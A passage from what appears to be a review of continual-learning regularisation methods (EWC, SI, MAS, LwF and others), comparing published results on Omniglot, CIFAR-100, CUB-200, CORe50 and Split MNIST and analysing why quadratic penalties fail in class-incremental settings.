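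When the network learned fungi, the smallest task, with five classes and 645 images, the accuracy of EWC, SI and MAS on the four earlier tasks dipped sharply. De Lange and colleagues found no unusual difference between fungi and the earlier groups, so they suspect that the network overfitted to the few images. EWC showed the same dip in the other two task orders. SI was unstable when the sequence began with amphibians, which had about 5,000 images, but competitive with EWC and MAS when it began with birds, which had 66,000, another sign that task order affects SI.

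On the eight datasets, all three penalties lost much of their earlier accuracy because the tasks were dissimilar, while PackNet came close to joint training. MAS scored 45.7 per cent, 7 points below the figure Aljundi and colleagues had reported, and SI fell short of its reported figure by a similar amount.

De Lange and colleagues traced the difference to the learning rate. They got results similar to the original ones when they restricted the search to rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005, which are close to the rates found in the original experiments by a grid search on validation data from all the tasks. At these low rates, the penalty methods reduced forgetting more and PackNet's accuracy fell. Their usual list of rates included 0.0001 but also went up to 0.01, and the search picks the rate that works best on the new task.

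## Results on Omniglot and the split image benchmarks

De Lange and colleagues tuned EWC, SI and MAS with the same search on Tiny ImageNet, and MAS outperformed the other two with most networks and task orders. Experiments with other data and tuning methods often produced a different ranking. The longest task sequence in these experiments is Omniglot's 50 handwritten alphabets, on which Schwarz and colleagues tested online EWC.

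Three later papers with overlapping authors also used Omniglot. *Uncertainty-based Continual Learning with Adaptive Regularization* (Ahn, Cha and colleagues, 2019) compared EWC and SI with UCL, which learns how uncertain each unit of the network is and holds the certain ones in place. *Continual Learning with Node-Importance based Adaptive Group Sparse Regularization* (Jung, Ahn and colleagues, 2020) added MAS to the comparison and proposed AGS-CL, which freezes important units exactly. *CPR* (Cha, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) ran EWC, SI and MAS with and without an extra loss term that discourages overconfident predictions. In all of these results, researchers proposing a rival method or an add-on tuned the older methods.

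### What fifty alphabets test

Omniglot has about 1,600 characters grouped into alphabets, and each alphabet is a task. In the multi-head version, each alphabet has its own head with one output per character. Schwarz and colleagues shrank the drawings to 28 × 28 pixels and added 20 randomly rotated and shifted copies of each one, and Ahn and colleagues did the same.

In Omniglot, training continues for 49 more tasks after the first alphabet, compared with four more after the first task of Split MNIST. If each new task reduced accuracy on an old one by 2 per cent of its current value, the old task would keep 92 per cent of its original accuracy after four more tasks and 37 per cent after 49. Forgetting at that rate would be hard to detect on a five-task benchmark.

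Schwarz and colleagues saw something like this with LwF, which penalises changed outputs. It preserved the first alphabet very well for up to five tasks and then struggled. Jung and colleagues found a more extreme case in HAT, a parameter isolation method that learns which units to reserve for each task. HAT scored 59 per cent on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, close to EWC, but 5.5 per cent on Omniglot.

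The alphabets also differ in size. Random guessing gives 5 per cent accuracy on an alphabet of 20 characters and 2.5 per cent on one of 40, yet average accuracy gives both alphabets equal weight. A single penalty strength must work for all the alphabets.

### The published Omniglot scores

The table lists average accuracy after one pass through the 50 alphabets. Brackets hold the standard deviation across runs where the authors give one.

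| Experiment | Order of alphabets | Runs | Method | Strength | Accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz and colleagues | random | 5 | Fine-tuning | – | 26.2 (4.6) | – |
| Schwarz and colleagues | random | 5 | LwF | 0.1 | 62.1 (2.0) | – |
| Schwarz and colleagues | random | 5 | EWC | 12.5 | 67.3 (4.7) | – |
| Schwarz and colleagues | random | 5 | Online EWC | 17.5 | 70.0 (3.2) | – |
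| Ahn and colleagues | not stated | 8 | EWC | 100,000 | 68.1 | – |
| Ahn and colleagues | not stated | 8 | SI | 1 | 74.2 | – |
| Jung and colleagues | fixed | 5 | EWC | 500,000 | 76.0 (20.2) | – |
| Jung and colleagues | fixed | 5 | SI | 0.85 | 54.9 (16.2) | – |
| Jung and colleagues | fixed | 5 | MAS | 7 | 81.4 (2.1) | – |
| Cha, Hsu and colleagues | random | 10 | EWC | 100,000 | 66.3 | 21.0 |
| Cha, Hsu and colleagues | random | 10 | SI | 8 | 84.8 | 2.5 |
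| Cha, Hsu and colleagues | random | 10 | MAS | 10 | 84.0 | 3.2 |

Only scores from the same experiment are strictly comparable. All four experiments used a network with four convolutional layers of 64 filters each, but Schwarz and colleagues halved the image's resolution after every layer, while the others halved it only twice. Going by the parameter counts, each head receives 64 inputs from the shared layers in the first network and 1,024 in the others. Schwarz and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent for 2,500 updates per alphabet, and the others with Adam for 100 passes. The λ values of 12.5 and 17.5 apply to rescaled Fisher information, so they can't be compared with the 100,000 further down. Schwarz and colleagues do not state whether the network had to choose among one alphabet's characters or all 1,600, though a score near 70 per cent suggests the former.

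The three later experiments use mostly the same setup, so when their results for the same method differ, the first explanation to consider is the penalty strength.

In the first experiment, online EWC scored 2.7 points above EWC with a separate penalty per alphabet, a difference smaller than the spread between task orders. Schwarz and colleagues then trained the network on the whole sequence repeatedly. After five passes, online EWC reached 79.2 per cent, EWC 76.0 and fine-tuning 60.7, while 50 separate networks, one per alphabet, averaged 88.3. They chose λ for the best score after five passes, so the single-pass scores in the table may be a little low.

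### A penalty too weak for EWC

In the experiment by Cha, Hsu and colleagues, EWC finished 18 points behind MAS, and forgetting accounts for the whole gap. They measured intransigence against a network fine-tuned without any penalty and found −2.3 points for EWC, −2.6 for SI and −2.5 for MAS, so the network learned new alphabets slightly better with each penalty than without one. The alphabets are alike enough that keeping old features helps with new ones. EWC could therefore have used a much stronger penalty.

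The search ranges support the same conclusion. Ahn and colleagues tried λ from 25 to 100,000 and found the largest value best, which usually means the optimum lies beyond the range. Jung and colleagues used 500,000 and got a higher average. *Incorporating Neuro-Inspired Adaptability for Continual Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) later searched from 100,000 to 10 million for EWC on Omniglot.

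A stronger penalty may not fully solve the problem, though. Jung and colleagues' EWC runs had a standard deviation of 20 points, although every run saw the alphabets in the same order. Four runs at 85 per cent and one at 40 would produce almost exactly their average and standard deviation. Jung and colleagues attribute the large variance of SI and RWalk to their path-based scores, but EWC, which has no path score, varied more than either. I would guess that training occasionally diverged under a strong penalty, but they do not report the individual runs.

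Results in *CPR* also suggest that EWC's penalty was too weak. Cha, Hsu and colleagues added a loss term that pushes the predicted probabilities towards an even spread over the classes, and left λ unchanged. EWC's accuracy rose from 66.3 to 83.9 per cent and its forgetting fell from 21.0 points to 3.2, while SI gained 1.4 points and MAS 2.8. Cha, Hsu and colleagues argue that the term steers training towards wide minima, where the loss stays low over a larger region. EWC's gain may have a simpler explanation, because the Fisher information shrinks as a network becomes certain of its answers, so a term that keeps the network less certain also keeps the penalty from fading. Both explanations could hold, since the term helped all three methods by about 3 points on CIFAR-100, where λ was not an obvious problem.

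SI's scores follow its strength, c, even more closely. It reached 54.9 per cent at c = 0.85, 74.2 at c = 1 and 84.8 at c = 8. Ahn and colleagues stopped their search at c = 1, which was again the best value they tried. At c = 8, SI scored higher than UCL, which had beaten it by almost ten points a year earlier with 83.9 per cent. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* argued for strong baselines in 2018, and SI on Omniglot is a good example of why they matter.

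MAS gave the most consistent results. It scored above 81 per cent with little spread in both experiments, using a regularisation strength of 7 in one and 10 in the other.

### Ten tasks from CIFAR-100

Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. The three later papers used the same network, which has six convolutional layers, dropout and a head for each task. The last two columns come from Cha, Hsu and colleagues.

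| Method | Ahn and colleagues (%) | Jung and colleagues (%) | Cha, Hsu and colleagues (%) | Forgetting (points) | Intransigence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 60.5 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 3.1 | 14.2 |
| SI | 60.0 | 60.3 | 61.4 | 11.1 | 5.7 |
| MAS | – | 61.5 | 61.7 | 4.2 | 11.6 |

The accuracies are within 2 points of each other, and Jung and colleagues report standard deviations of about 1 point. Here the best regularisation strengths also agree across papers, at about 10,000 for EWC, 1 for SI and 3 or 4 for MAS.

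On CIFAR-100, the three methods have similar average accuracy but lose it in different ways. Fine-tuning reached about 77 per cent on each new task, and each method's shortfall from that figure comes from learning new tasks less well and from forgetting them. EWC finished 17 points short, with 14 lost to poorer learning and about 3 to forgetting, while SI lost about 6 and 10. SI forgot the most on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Its better learning of new tasks made up for this on CIFAR-100, but on Tiny ImageNet it finished far behind MAS. On the CIFAR-100 results, someone who cares most about the oldest task would prefer EWC or MAS, and SI would be better for the newest.

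In Aryal's 2026 rerun, EWC narrowly beat MAS and SI on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. Across these four experiments, EWC and MAS each came first twice, always by a small margin. One of EWC's wins was in Ahn and colleagues' comparison, which did not include MAS.

The popular variant that starts with all of CIFAR-10 separates the methods slightly better. Jung and colleagues measured 70.0 per cent for EWC, 71.5 for SI and 72.1 for MAS, with standard deviations of 0.7 or less, and Cha, Hsu and colleagues found the same order. EWC again came last in Benzing's experiments on a shorter version, but SI came first.

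Cha, Hsu and colleagues also moved the CIFAR-10 task to the end of the sequence. EWC fell from 69.5 to 58.1 per cent, SI from 71.3 to 61.2 and MAS from 72.4 to 61.4. A network that starts with the much larger CIFAR-10 task has good features before it reaches the small tasks. Oren and Wolf, in *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021), leave out the sequence that starts with CIFAR-10 because the large first task hides a method's tendency to overfit early. That seems right, so scores from the two kinds of CIFAR sequence should never be listed in the same column.

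### Birds, and a sequence of unrelated datasets

CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, which the same authors split into ten tasks of 20. The species differ in details such as the colour of a wing bar, and there are few images of each, so both experiments started from pretrained networks.

Jung and colleagues used AlexNet and obtained 80.5 per cent for EWC, 80.4 for SI and 79.6 for MAS. The standard deviations were around 1 point, so the three methods performed about equally well. Cha, Hsu and colleagues used the more modern ResNet-18 and obtained 57.5 per cent for EWC and 60.5 for SI. EWC lost only 8 points per task to forgetting, which cannot explain a gap of 20 points or more. Adding those points back suggests that even fine-tuning reached only about 75 per cent on each new group of birds, lower than AlexNet's accuracy at the end of the whole sequence. The difference must come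 mostly from how the two teams trained their networks on birds.

The penalty strengths differ even more. EWC's best λ was 40 in the first experiment and 300,000 in the second, a factor of 7,500 on the same bird dataset. SI's best value rose from 0.75 to 50. *Incorporating Neuro-Inspired Adaptability for Continual Learning in Artificial Intelligence* searched only λ values between 0.5 and 20 for EWC on CUB-200.

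MAS loses its advantage when the tasks have little in common. Jung and colleagues trained an AlexNet from scratch on eight datasets, including digits, traffic signs, faces and clothing. EWC averaged 52.2 per cent and MAS 41.5, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 4.2. This gap is much larger than any between the two methods on CIFAR-100, where MAS was ahead. MAS also beat EWC, by about 4 points, on the eight-dataset sequence of De Lange and colleagues, but that network was pretrained and the datasets were different.

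Across all these experiments, MAS is the safest choice for a network trained from scratch on many similar tasks, mainly because its regularisation strength is easy to tune. The ranking of EWC and SI changes from one paper to the next, and on Omniglot it depends on whether the search over regularisation strengths covered a wide enough range.

### LwF with a better network

In Schwarz and colleagues' Omniglot results, LwF trailed both forms of EWC. In the supplement to *CPR*, it scored 52.1 per cent on Split CIFAR-100, while each of the three penalties scored at least 60. Oren and Wolf argue that such comparisons put LwF at a disadvantage because researchers run it on old network architectures that do not suit it.

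The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of LwF and online EWC on CIFAR-100, divided into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. Each experiment was run five times, with the classes in a new random order each time. AlexNet here is a small network of that type, and Wide ResNet is a residual network with five times the usual number of filters per layer. Augmentation means randomly flipping, shifting and recolouring the training images.

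| Method | Network | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | AlexNet, dropout | 36.6 | 28.1 | 31.3 |
| LwF | AlexNet, no dropout | 56.6 | 67.0 | 75.5 |
| LwF | Wide ResNet | 64.2 | 71.2 | 79.4 |
| LwF | Wide ResNet, augmentation | 80.3 | 83.7 | 86.6 |
| Online EWC | AlexNet, dropout | 58.6 | 64.1 | 74.0 |
| Online EWC | AlexNet, dropout, augmentation | 62.9 | 68.4 | 75.2 |
| Joint training | Wide ResNet, augmentation | 85.3 | 89.9 | 93.2 |

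Accuracy rises with the number of tasks in every row except the first. This is partly because more tasks mean fewer classes in each, so the columns cannot be compared.

Removing dropout more than doubled LwF's score on ten tasks. With dropout, LwF's constraint on the outputs acts on a different random set of weights at every step. This would also explain LwF's poor result in *CPR*, whose CIFAR network used dropout. It does not explain the Omniglot result, since Schwarz and colleagues mention no dropout there. Oren and Wolf did not test Omniglot, but LwF lost only about 2 points per task over their longest sequence, 40 tasks from Tiny ImageNet, so sequence length alone does not make LwF fail.

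Augmentation reduced LwF's overfitting and made the new images a broader substitute for the old ones. LwF's accuracy on ten tasks rose by 12.5 points, and its forgetting fell from 2.9 points to 0.6.

The comparison with EWC is less convincing because Oren and Wolf took EWC's settings from an earlier paper instead of searching for their own. With those settings, EWC forgot nothing on CIFAR-100, and old tasks even improved by a fraction of a point, so its whole shortfall came from learning new tasks poorly. A weaker penalty would probably have scored higher. Oren and Wolf grant that the two losses could be balanced more carefully.

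They also report that EWC did badly on the Wide ResNet. Such networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity with averages taken from the current data. Those averages change when a new task arrives, even if a penalty keeps every weight fixed. Oren and Wolf conjecture that LwF does better because it constrains only the final outputs and lets the rest of the network adjust. This is plausible, but using a λ chosen for a different network could also explain EWC's failure. They left out SI and MAS because MAS had only slightly outperformed LwF in De Lange and colleagues' survey.

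### Old scores in new tables

The Omniglot scores date from 2018 to 2020 and come from small networks, so they are best treated as historical results. Similar scores still appear as baselines, however. Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar (2026), in *SPARS*, propose a method that freezes the most important parameters and penalises changes to their neighbours. On five task-incremental tasks from CIFAR-10, they report 68.3 per cent for online EWC, 68.1 for SI and 89.4 for their own method. They took both baseline scores from an earlier paper.

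In van de Ven's 2025 runs on the same split of CIFAR-10, EWC scored between 83 and 85 per cent with a tuned λ, and a network trained with no penalty scored 69.5 per cent. The networks and training schedules differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the copied EWC baseline is close to van de Ven's score with no penalty. On Tiny ImageNet, the copied scores put EWC 17 points behind SI, whereas De Lange and colleagues found EWC ahead on their base network. Much of the 21-point lead over EWC on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

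## CORe50, and what happens when the task label is withheld

The networks in the Omniglot, CIFAR-100 and bird experiments received the task label. CORe50, an image benchmark also used to compare EWC, SI and LwF, normally tests networks without it.

For *CORe50*, Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017) filmed 50 household objects, five from each of ten categories such as cups, scissors and remote controls. An operator held each object at arm's length and turned it slowly in front of a camera for 15 seconds. They filmed every object in 11 sessions with different backgrounds and lighting, three of them outdoors, which produced about 165,000 frames of 128 × 128 pixels. The training images come from eight sessions and the test images from the other three, so a network has to recognise the objects in places where it has never seen them. By default each object is its own class, so the network must tell one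 cup from another.

The benchmark has three protocols. CORe50 calls each stage of a sequence a batch.

- **New conditions:** eight batches, one per training session, each showing all 50 objects.
- **New classes:** nine batches. The first contains ten objects and each later one adds five, with film from all eight sessions.
- **Both:** 79 batches, which mix new objects with new film of familiar ones.

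In all three protocols, the network has one shared output layer and receives no task label, so the best-known CORe50 results are not task-incremental. The first protocol is domain-incremental, and *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses CORe50 this way. The second is class-incremental. The test set covers all 50 objects from the start, so a network that has seen only the first ten cannot score above 20 per cent.

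CORe50's *Leaderboard* gives final accuracies for a reduced CaffeNet, a network much like AlexNet, averaged over ten batch orders. The EWC, LwF and iCaRL figures are early, unpublished results.

| Method | New conditions (%) | New classes (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 54.7 | 10.8 | 19.4 |
| EWC | 57.4 | 26.2 | 28.3 |
| LwF | 59.4 | 27.6 | 28.9 |
| iCaRL | – | 43.6 | – |
| Joint training | 65.2 | 64.7 | 64.1 |

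New conditions cause little forgetting because every batch contains all the objects. EWC gains 2.7 points in this setting, less than the spread between batch orders, which was 6.2 points for fine-tuning. With new classes, a fine-tuned model recognises little more than the last five objects it was trained on, which make up a tenth of the test set. EWC more than doubles fine-tuning's score but remains 38 points below joint training.

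### EWC, SI and AR1 on new classes

Maltoni and Lomonaco later ran the new-classes protocol on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, both pretrained on ImageNet. GoogLeNet is deeper and lacks the large fully connected layers that CaffeNet has before its output. They tuned each method on one order of the classes and kept the settings for nine other orders. Trained on all the data at once, CaffeNet reached 74.1 per cent accuracy and GoogLeNet 91.3.

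They capped the importances for EWC and SI at 0.001, the remedy described earlier. After three batches on CaffeNet, only about one weight in 1,000 had reached the cap with EWC, and about a tenth as many with SI. The cap let them raise λ to 50 million on CaffeNet and 34 million on GoogLeNet.

Such values look extreme partly because they used a batched Fisher, computed on up to 256 images at a time, which gives much smaller importances. With a learning rate of 0.000025, a CaffeNet weight whose importance is at the ceiling has ηλΩ = 0.000025 × 50,000,000 × 0.001 = 1.25, which is slightly above their recommended limit of 1 but still stable.

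On CaffeNet, EWC and SI performed about equally, and EWC stopped improving after five or six batches. On GoogLeNet, EWC did much better and SI clearly worse. Maltoni and Lomonaco plot these results as curves, but Wizwand's benchmark page *Instance Classification on CORe50 (instance)* lists 43.3 per cent for EWC, 34.1 for LwF, 26.8 for SI and 69.5 for AR1, the method Maltoni and Lomonaco proposed. They report about 70 per cent for AR1 on GoogLeNet, so the other figures probably come from the same GoogLeNet runs.

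They offer two explanations for these differences. The first is that the fully connected layers of CaffeNet matter for recognising every object, which makes them hard to constrain precisely. Removing them raised EWC's accuracy by a few points, although the network became smaller. The second is that SI gives no importance to a weight that training did not move. The output weights of objects that have not appeared yet stay near zero during the first batch, so SI leaves them free to change, although raising them later would change the network's answers for the first objects.

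AR1 treats the output layer separately and uses SI only for the layers below. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Set a temporary copy of the output weights to zero.
2. Train the temporary weights on the new objects without a penalty, and the shared layers with SI's penalty.
3. Subtract the average of all the temporary weights from those of the new objects, and store the results permanently.
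4. Use the stored weights for testing.

The stored weights of old objects never change, and the subtraction keeps any one batch from having systematically larger outputs than the rest. Handling the output layer this way allowed SI's λ to fall from tens of millions to 800,000 and the shared layers to train at roughly ten times the learning rate.

A simpler version of AR1, which freezes the shared layers after the first batch, also beat EWC, SI and LwF on GoogLeNet. Much of AR1's advantage therefore seems to come from the output layer rather than from a better use of importances.

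Maltoni and Lomonaco also tested EWC, SI and LwF on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 sequence with and without the task label. Every method's average accuracy was more than 30 points lower without the label.

### CORe50 with the task label

A few researchers have supplied the task label on CORe50. *CVPR 2020 Continual Learning in Computer Vision Competition* (Lomonaco, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2020) reports a contest in which one track used the new-classes protocol with a task label in both training and testing. The best team reached 99 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for a basic replay method and 93 per cent for a later version of AR1 that also replays stored activations.

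Plain fine-tuning scored 2 per cent, the same as random guessing among all 50 objects. Random guessing with the task label would be among only five or ten objects and would score at least 10 per cent, so this baseline apparently did not use the label. It is therefore not a useful lower bound for task-incremental learning.

About 45 per cent of the finalists used regularisation, but only one team used it without replay or a special architecture. The results include no score for EWC, SI or MAS alone. *DualNet* (2021) and its extension, *Continual Learning, Fast and Slow* (2022), also test networks on CORe50 with the task label, but the extension stores 50 examples per task. There seems to be no published task-incremental comparison of the three penalties on CORe50.

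### The same digits in all three scenarios

CORe50 changes the images and the network along with the test conditions, so it can't isolate the effect of the task label. Van de Ven and Tolias ran Split MNIST and permuted MNIST in all three scenarios, using the same network for every method. The network had two hidden layers, with 400 units each for Split MNIST and 1,000 each for permuted MNIST. They chose each penalty's strength by grid search and repeated every experiment 20 times. The tables show average accuracy in per cent.

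| Split MNIST | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| Online EWC | 99.1 | 64.3 | 20.0 |
| SI | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 |
| Generated replay | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

| Permuted MNIST | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
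|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 81.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |
| EWC | 94.7 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Online EWC | 96.0 | 94.4 | 33.9 |
| SI | 94.8 | 95.3 | 29.3 |
| LwF | 69.8 | 72.6 | 22.6 |
| Generated replay | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| Joint training | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

On Split MNIST, EWC, online EWC and SI are nearly perfect when given the task label, but score only about 20 per cent in the class-incremental test. A network would get that score if it recognised 8s and 9s and classified every other digit as an 8 or a 9. The three methods perform almost identically in both cases.

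The domain-incremental results differ greatly between the two benchmarks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' overlap scores suggest that the tasks in permuted MNIST can share the later layers and rely on different weights in the early ones. In Split MNIST, the two outputs stand for even and odd, but each task shows only one digit of each kind. The network can separate 2 from 3 using features that misclassify 0s and 1s, and holding old weights in place does not lead it to learn features that work for both pairs. Networks trained with the penalties score about 65 per cent, where chance is 50.

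In class-incremental permuted MNIST, the network must identify both the digit and the permutation, which makes 100 classes. The penalties beat fine-tuning, with online EWC ahead by almost 17 points, but they remain more than 60 points below joint training.

### Why old classes lose to new ones

Suppose a network with one shared output layer has learned 0s and 1s and now trains on 2s and 3s with EWC. The collapse happens in stages:

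1. EWC gives high importance to the weights that separate 0 from 1. The output weights for 2 and 3 have played no part so far, so their importance is zero or close to it.
2. Every new image is a 2 or a 3. Whatever the image looks like, the loss falls if the outputs for 2 and 3 rise and the outputs for 0 and 1 fall.
3. The penalty resists changes to the old output weights, but the new ones can move freely. Even a very strong penalty leaves this route open.
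4. No image of a 0 arrives to show that the output for 2 has become too high on 0s.
5. At test time, an image of a 0 may still produce a higher output for 0 than for 1, as the penalty intended. But the outputs for 2 and 3 are higher than both, and the network answers 2 or 3.

With the task label, the network would compare only the outputs for 0 and 1 in the last step and could still answer correctly. Leaving the old classes out of the loss during the second task does not solve the problem either. The loss then no longer pushes the old outputs down, but it also doesn't constrain the new outputs relative to the old ones. Adding 10 to the outputs for both 2 and 3 would leave that loss unchanged and could make the network call every 0 a 2 or a 3.

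Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, turn this into a general argument. They assume that the penalty works perfectly, so the network never forgets how to separate the old classes from one another. To classify an old image correctly, the network must also score the image's own class above every new class. Training can never check or correct this comparison, because the output weights of the new classes do not exist during the first task and the old image is no longer available during the second.

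They illustrate the argument with four points in a plane. Each class has two output weights, and its score for a point is the sum of each coordinate times the matching weight. Classes 0 and 1 have the weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which separate the two points of the first task. Training on the second task gives class 2 the weights (1, 2) and class 3 the weights (−1, 3), and leaves the old weights unchanged.

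| Point | True class | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

The classifier gets all four points right when the task label limits its comparison to the two classes of the right task, but gets all four wrong when it has to pick the highest score without the label.

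The failure is avoidable in principle, because the weights (1, −2) for class 2 and (−1, −1) for class 3 classify all four points correctly without any change to the old weights. But training on the second task does not favour them. Comparing all four classes on the new points would rule out the weights in the table, but would still allow (1, −2) for class 2 and (−4, 0) for class 3. These classify both new points correctly but misclassify the first old point, which scores 4 for class 3 and 1 for its own class.

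The shared layers have a similar problem. In another of Lesort and colleagues' examples, a network first learns to tell white cats from black cats, and then white dogs from black dogs. Colour is enough for both tasks, so the network may never learn the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and protecting its weights would not add them.

Lomonaco and Maltoni deliberately spread the objects of each CORe50 category over different batches, to make each batch more varied. A network may therefore learn to tell cups from scissors within a batch but never train on two different cups in the same batch.

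The extreme case is a task with a single class. The network can get every training answer right by raising one output, so it does not learn to distinguish classes, and the penalty has no such knowledge to protect. *Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches* (2019) later divided CORe50 into as many as 391 batches, and in the competition's version of that protocol each batch contains just one object.

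Lesort and colleagues also trained a network in turn on handwritten digits, items of clothing and Japanese characters, with ten classes in each dataset. EWC clearly beat fine-tuning when each dataset had its own output head, but was hardly better when one output layer covered all 30 classes. They chose EWC's λ for the multi-head test and reused it in the single-head test, so a separate search might have improved EWC's single-head result somewhat.

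Their proof shows only that a penalty cannot guarantee correct comparisons between old and new classes, so a network may still get some of them right. EWC reached 43 per cent on CORe50, far above the 10 per cent a network would get by recognising only the last five objects. EWC with logits reversal did better still on sequences that began with half of the classes. In the CORe50 runs, the network started with good features and trained for only two passes per batch at a very low learning rate, so the new outputs probably had little chance to outgrow the old ones.

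### Control minimisation

De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, trace the problem to the gradient. The gradient from an image of a 2 has one part that helps the network recognise 2s and another that suppresses the outputs for 0 and 1. The second part is harmful, and it varies between images because it depends on which units the image activates. A penalty's gradient depends only on the current parameters, so it is the same for every image. It can offset the average harm but not the variation between images, and it also opposes the useful part of the gradient.

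If this is right, more accurate importance estimates should not help. De Haan and colleagues tested this on two Split MNIST tasks with a network small enough to compute the full Fisher information, including the interactions between parameters that EWC ignores. EWC's diagonal version matches the full one poorly, with a similarity of about 0.09, where 1 means the same pattern. Using the full version reduced the rise in the first task's loss, but the loss over all four digits still fell at first and then rose again, as it did with EWC and with no penalty. This is good evidence that inaccurate curvature estimates are not the main obstacle.

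But their explanation seems incomplete. Training averages gradients over many images, so variation between images may matter less than they suggest. Even a penalty that cancelled the harmful part exactly would not train the network to give a low output for class 2 when shown an image of a 0.

Equilibrium Fisher control (EFC) turns EWC's penalty into a signal that acts on units while the network processes an image. A unit receives a strong signal if the image activates important connections that have moved from their anchors. The network's activity then settles into a state that fits the new label with as little extra adjustment as possible, and training moves the weights towards producing that state unaided. Because the signal depends on the image, it can hold back harmful changes for one image and allow useful ones for another.

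De Haan and colleagues compared EFC with the penalties on Split MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, they trained only one hidden layer and the output layer on top of a frozen ResNet-18 that had been pretrained on other images. DER++, a replay method, stored 200 images. Each cell gives task-incremental and then class-incremental accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Split MNIST | CIFAR-10, frozen encoder | Tiny ImageNet, frozen encoder |
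|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.1 / 19.3 | 95.5 / 19.6 | 28.0 / 3.8 |
| EWC | 97.2 / 19.8 | 95.5 / 20.9 | 34.2 / 4.6 |
| Online EWC | 99.2 / 20.2 | 95.9 / 21.2 | 35.5 / 4.8 |
| SI | 97.5 / 19.7 | 92.6 / 19.8 | 35.5 / 4.7 |
| EFC | 98.3 / 51.4 | 96.2 / 50.2 | 37.2 / 8.8 |
| DER++ | 98.6 / 71.1 | 95.4 / 62.3 | 39.0 / 10.5 |
| Joint training | 99.7 / 98.2 | 98.3 / 92.2 | 82.0 / 60.0 |

On CIFAR-10, joint training reached 92.2 per cent without the task label, so the frozen features are good enough to separate all ten classes. EWC, online EWC and SI still scored about 20 per cent, which means that they recognised little beyond the last two classes, because the classifier never compared old classes with new ones.

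With the task label, the methods differ much less. Fine-tuning already reached 95.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, so a penalty had little forgetting to prevent. EWC and SI scored below fine-tuning on Split MNIST, but fine-tuning used plain gradient descent and the others used Adam, so the penalties may not be the cause. Online EWC beat EFC there, so EFC's advantage lies mainly in the class-incremental tests.

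EFC more than doubled the penalties' class-incremental accuracy on the first two benchmarks without storing images. It wrongly assigned some old images to new classes and some new images to old ones, whereas online EWC assigned nearly everything to the latest task. But half of EFC's answers were still wrong, and its 8.8 per cent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is far below the 60.0 per cent of joint training. EFC must let the network's activity settle for every update, which takes much more computation than ordinary training. De Haan and colleagues say EFC does not scale well to larger networks.

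### Replay, bias correction and pretrained features

Replay supplies the missing comparison between old and new classes. When a few 0s appear among the 2s and 3s, the loss rises whenever the network's output for 2 increases on an image of a 0. In van de Ven and Tolias's Split MNIST test, replaying generated images brought class-incremental accuracy to 91.8 per cent, and iCaRL reached 94.6 per cent with 2,000 stored images. They caution that digits are unusually easy to generate. In the CORe50 competition, about 90 per cent of finalists used replay, often with large memories. The maximum memory size averaged some 26,000 images, about a fifth of the training set.

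Storing enough images can make the penalty unnecessary. *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning* (2019) tested a later version of AR1 on the 391-batch protocol with and without SI's penalty. The penalty helped with 500 stored images or none, but with enough images the network did slightly better without it, and with 3,000 it finished only 5 per cent below joint training. Replay can also be slow, though running time varies greatly between methods. *Architect, Regularize and Replay (ARR)*, a 2023 successor to AR1, reports that iCaRL needed about 14 days on the same protocol, while the other methods took less than an hour.

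Bias correction adjusts the network's outputs without changing its features, so that it does not favour classes simply because they are recent. AR1, for example, subtracts the average weight, while a team in the CORe50 competition divided each output by how common its class was in the training data. Such corrections take little compute and need few or no old images, but they can only remove a class's overall advantage. If the network has never learned to distinguish cats from dogs, adjusting the output levels will not separate them.

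Pretrained features help with that, because a network trained on ImageNet has already learned to distinguish many kinds of object. All the competition's finalists started from such a network. In the frozen-encoder test, an ordinary output layer on top of such features still collapses, so the classifier has to change too.

*Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (2021) does this by modelling what the images of each class look like and choosing the class whose model best fits a new image. This makes the scores of old and new classes comparable even though the classes never appear together in training, and learning a new class does not have to change the model of an old one. On CORe50's ten categories, with a frozen pretrained ResNet-18 and a single pass through the images, this classifier performed about as well as streaming linear discriminant analysis, which stores an average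 feature vector for each class and one shared measure of spread. Both performed much better than the other methods tested.

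## Where the penalties fall short even with the task label

A network that receives the task label, or whose tasks all share one set of answers, never has to choose between an old class and a new one. EWC, SI and MAS can still perform badly in these settings, and network size, dropout and a poorly chosen λ explain only part of the failure. All three methods score each parameter separately, build a quadratic penalty around one set of parameter values, and add up the scores as tasks arrive. Each of these simplifications discards information about the old tasks.

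### Parameters that interact

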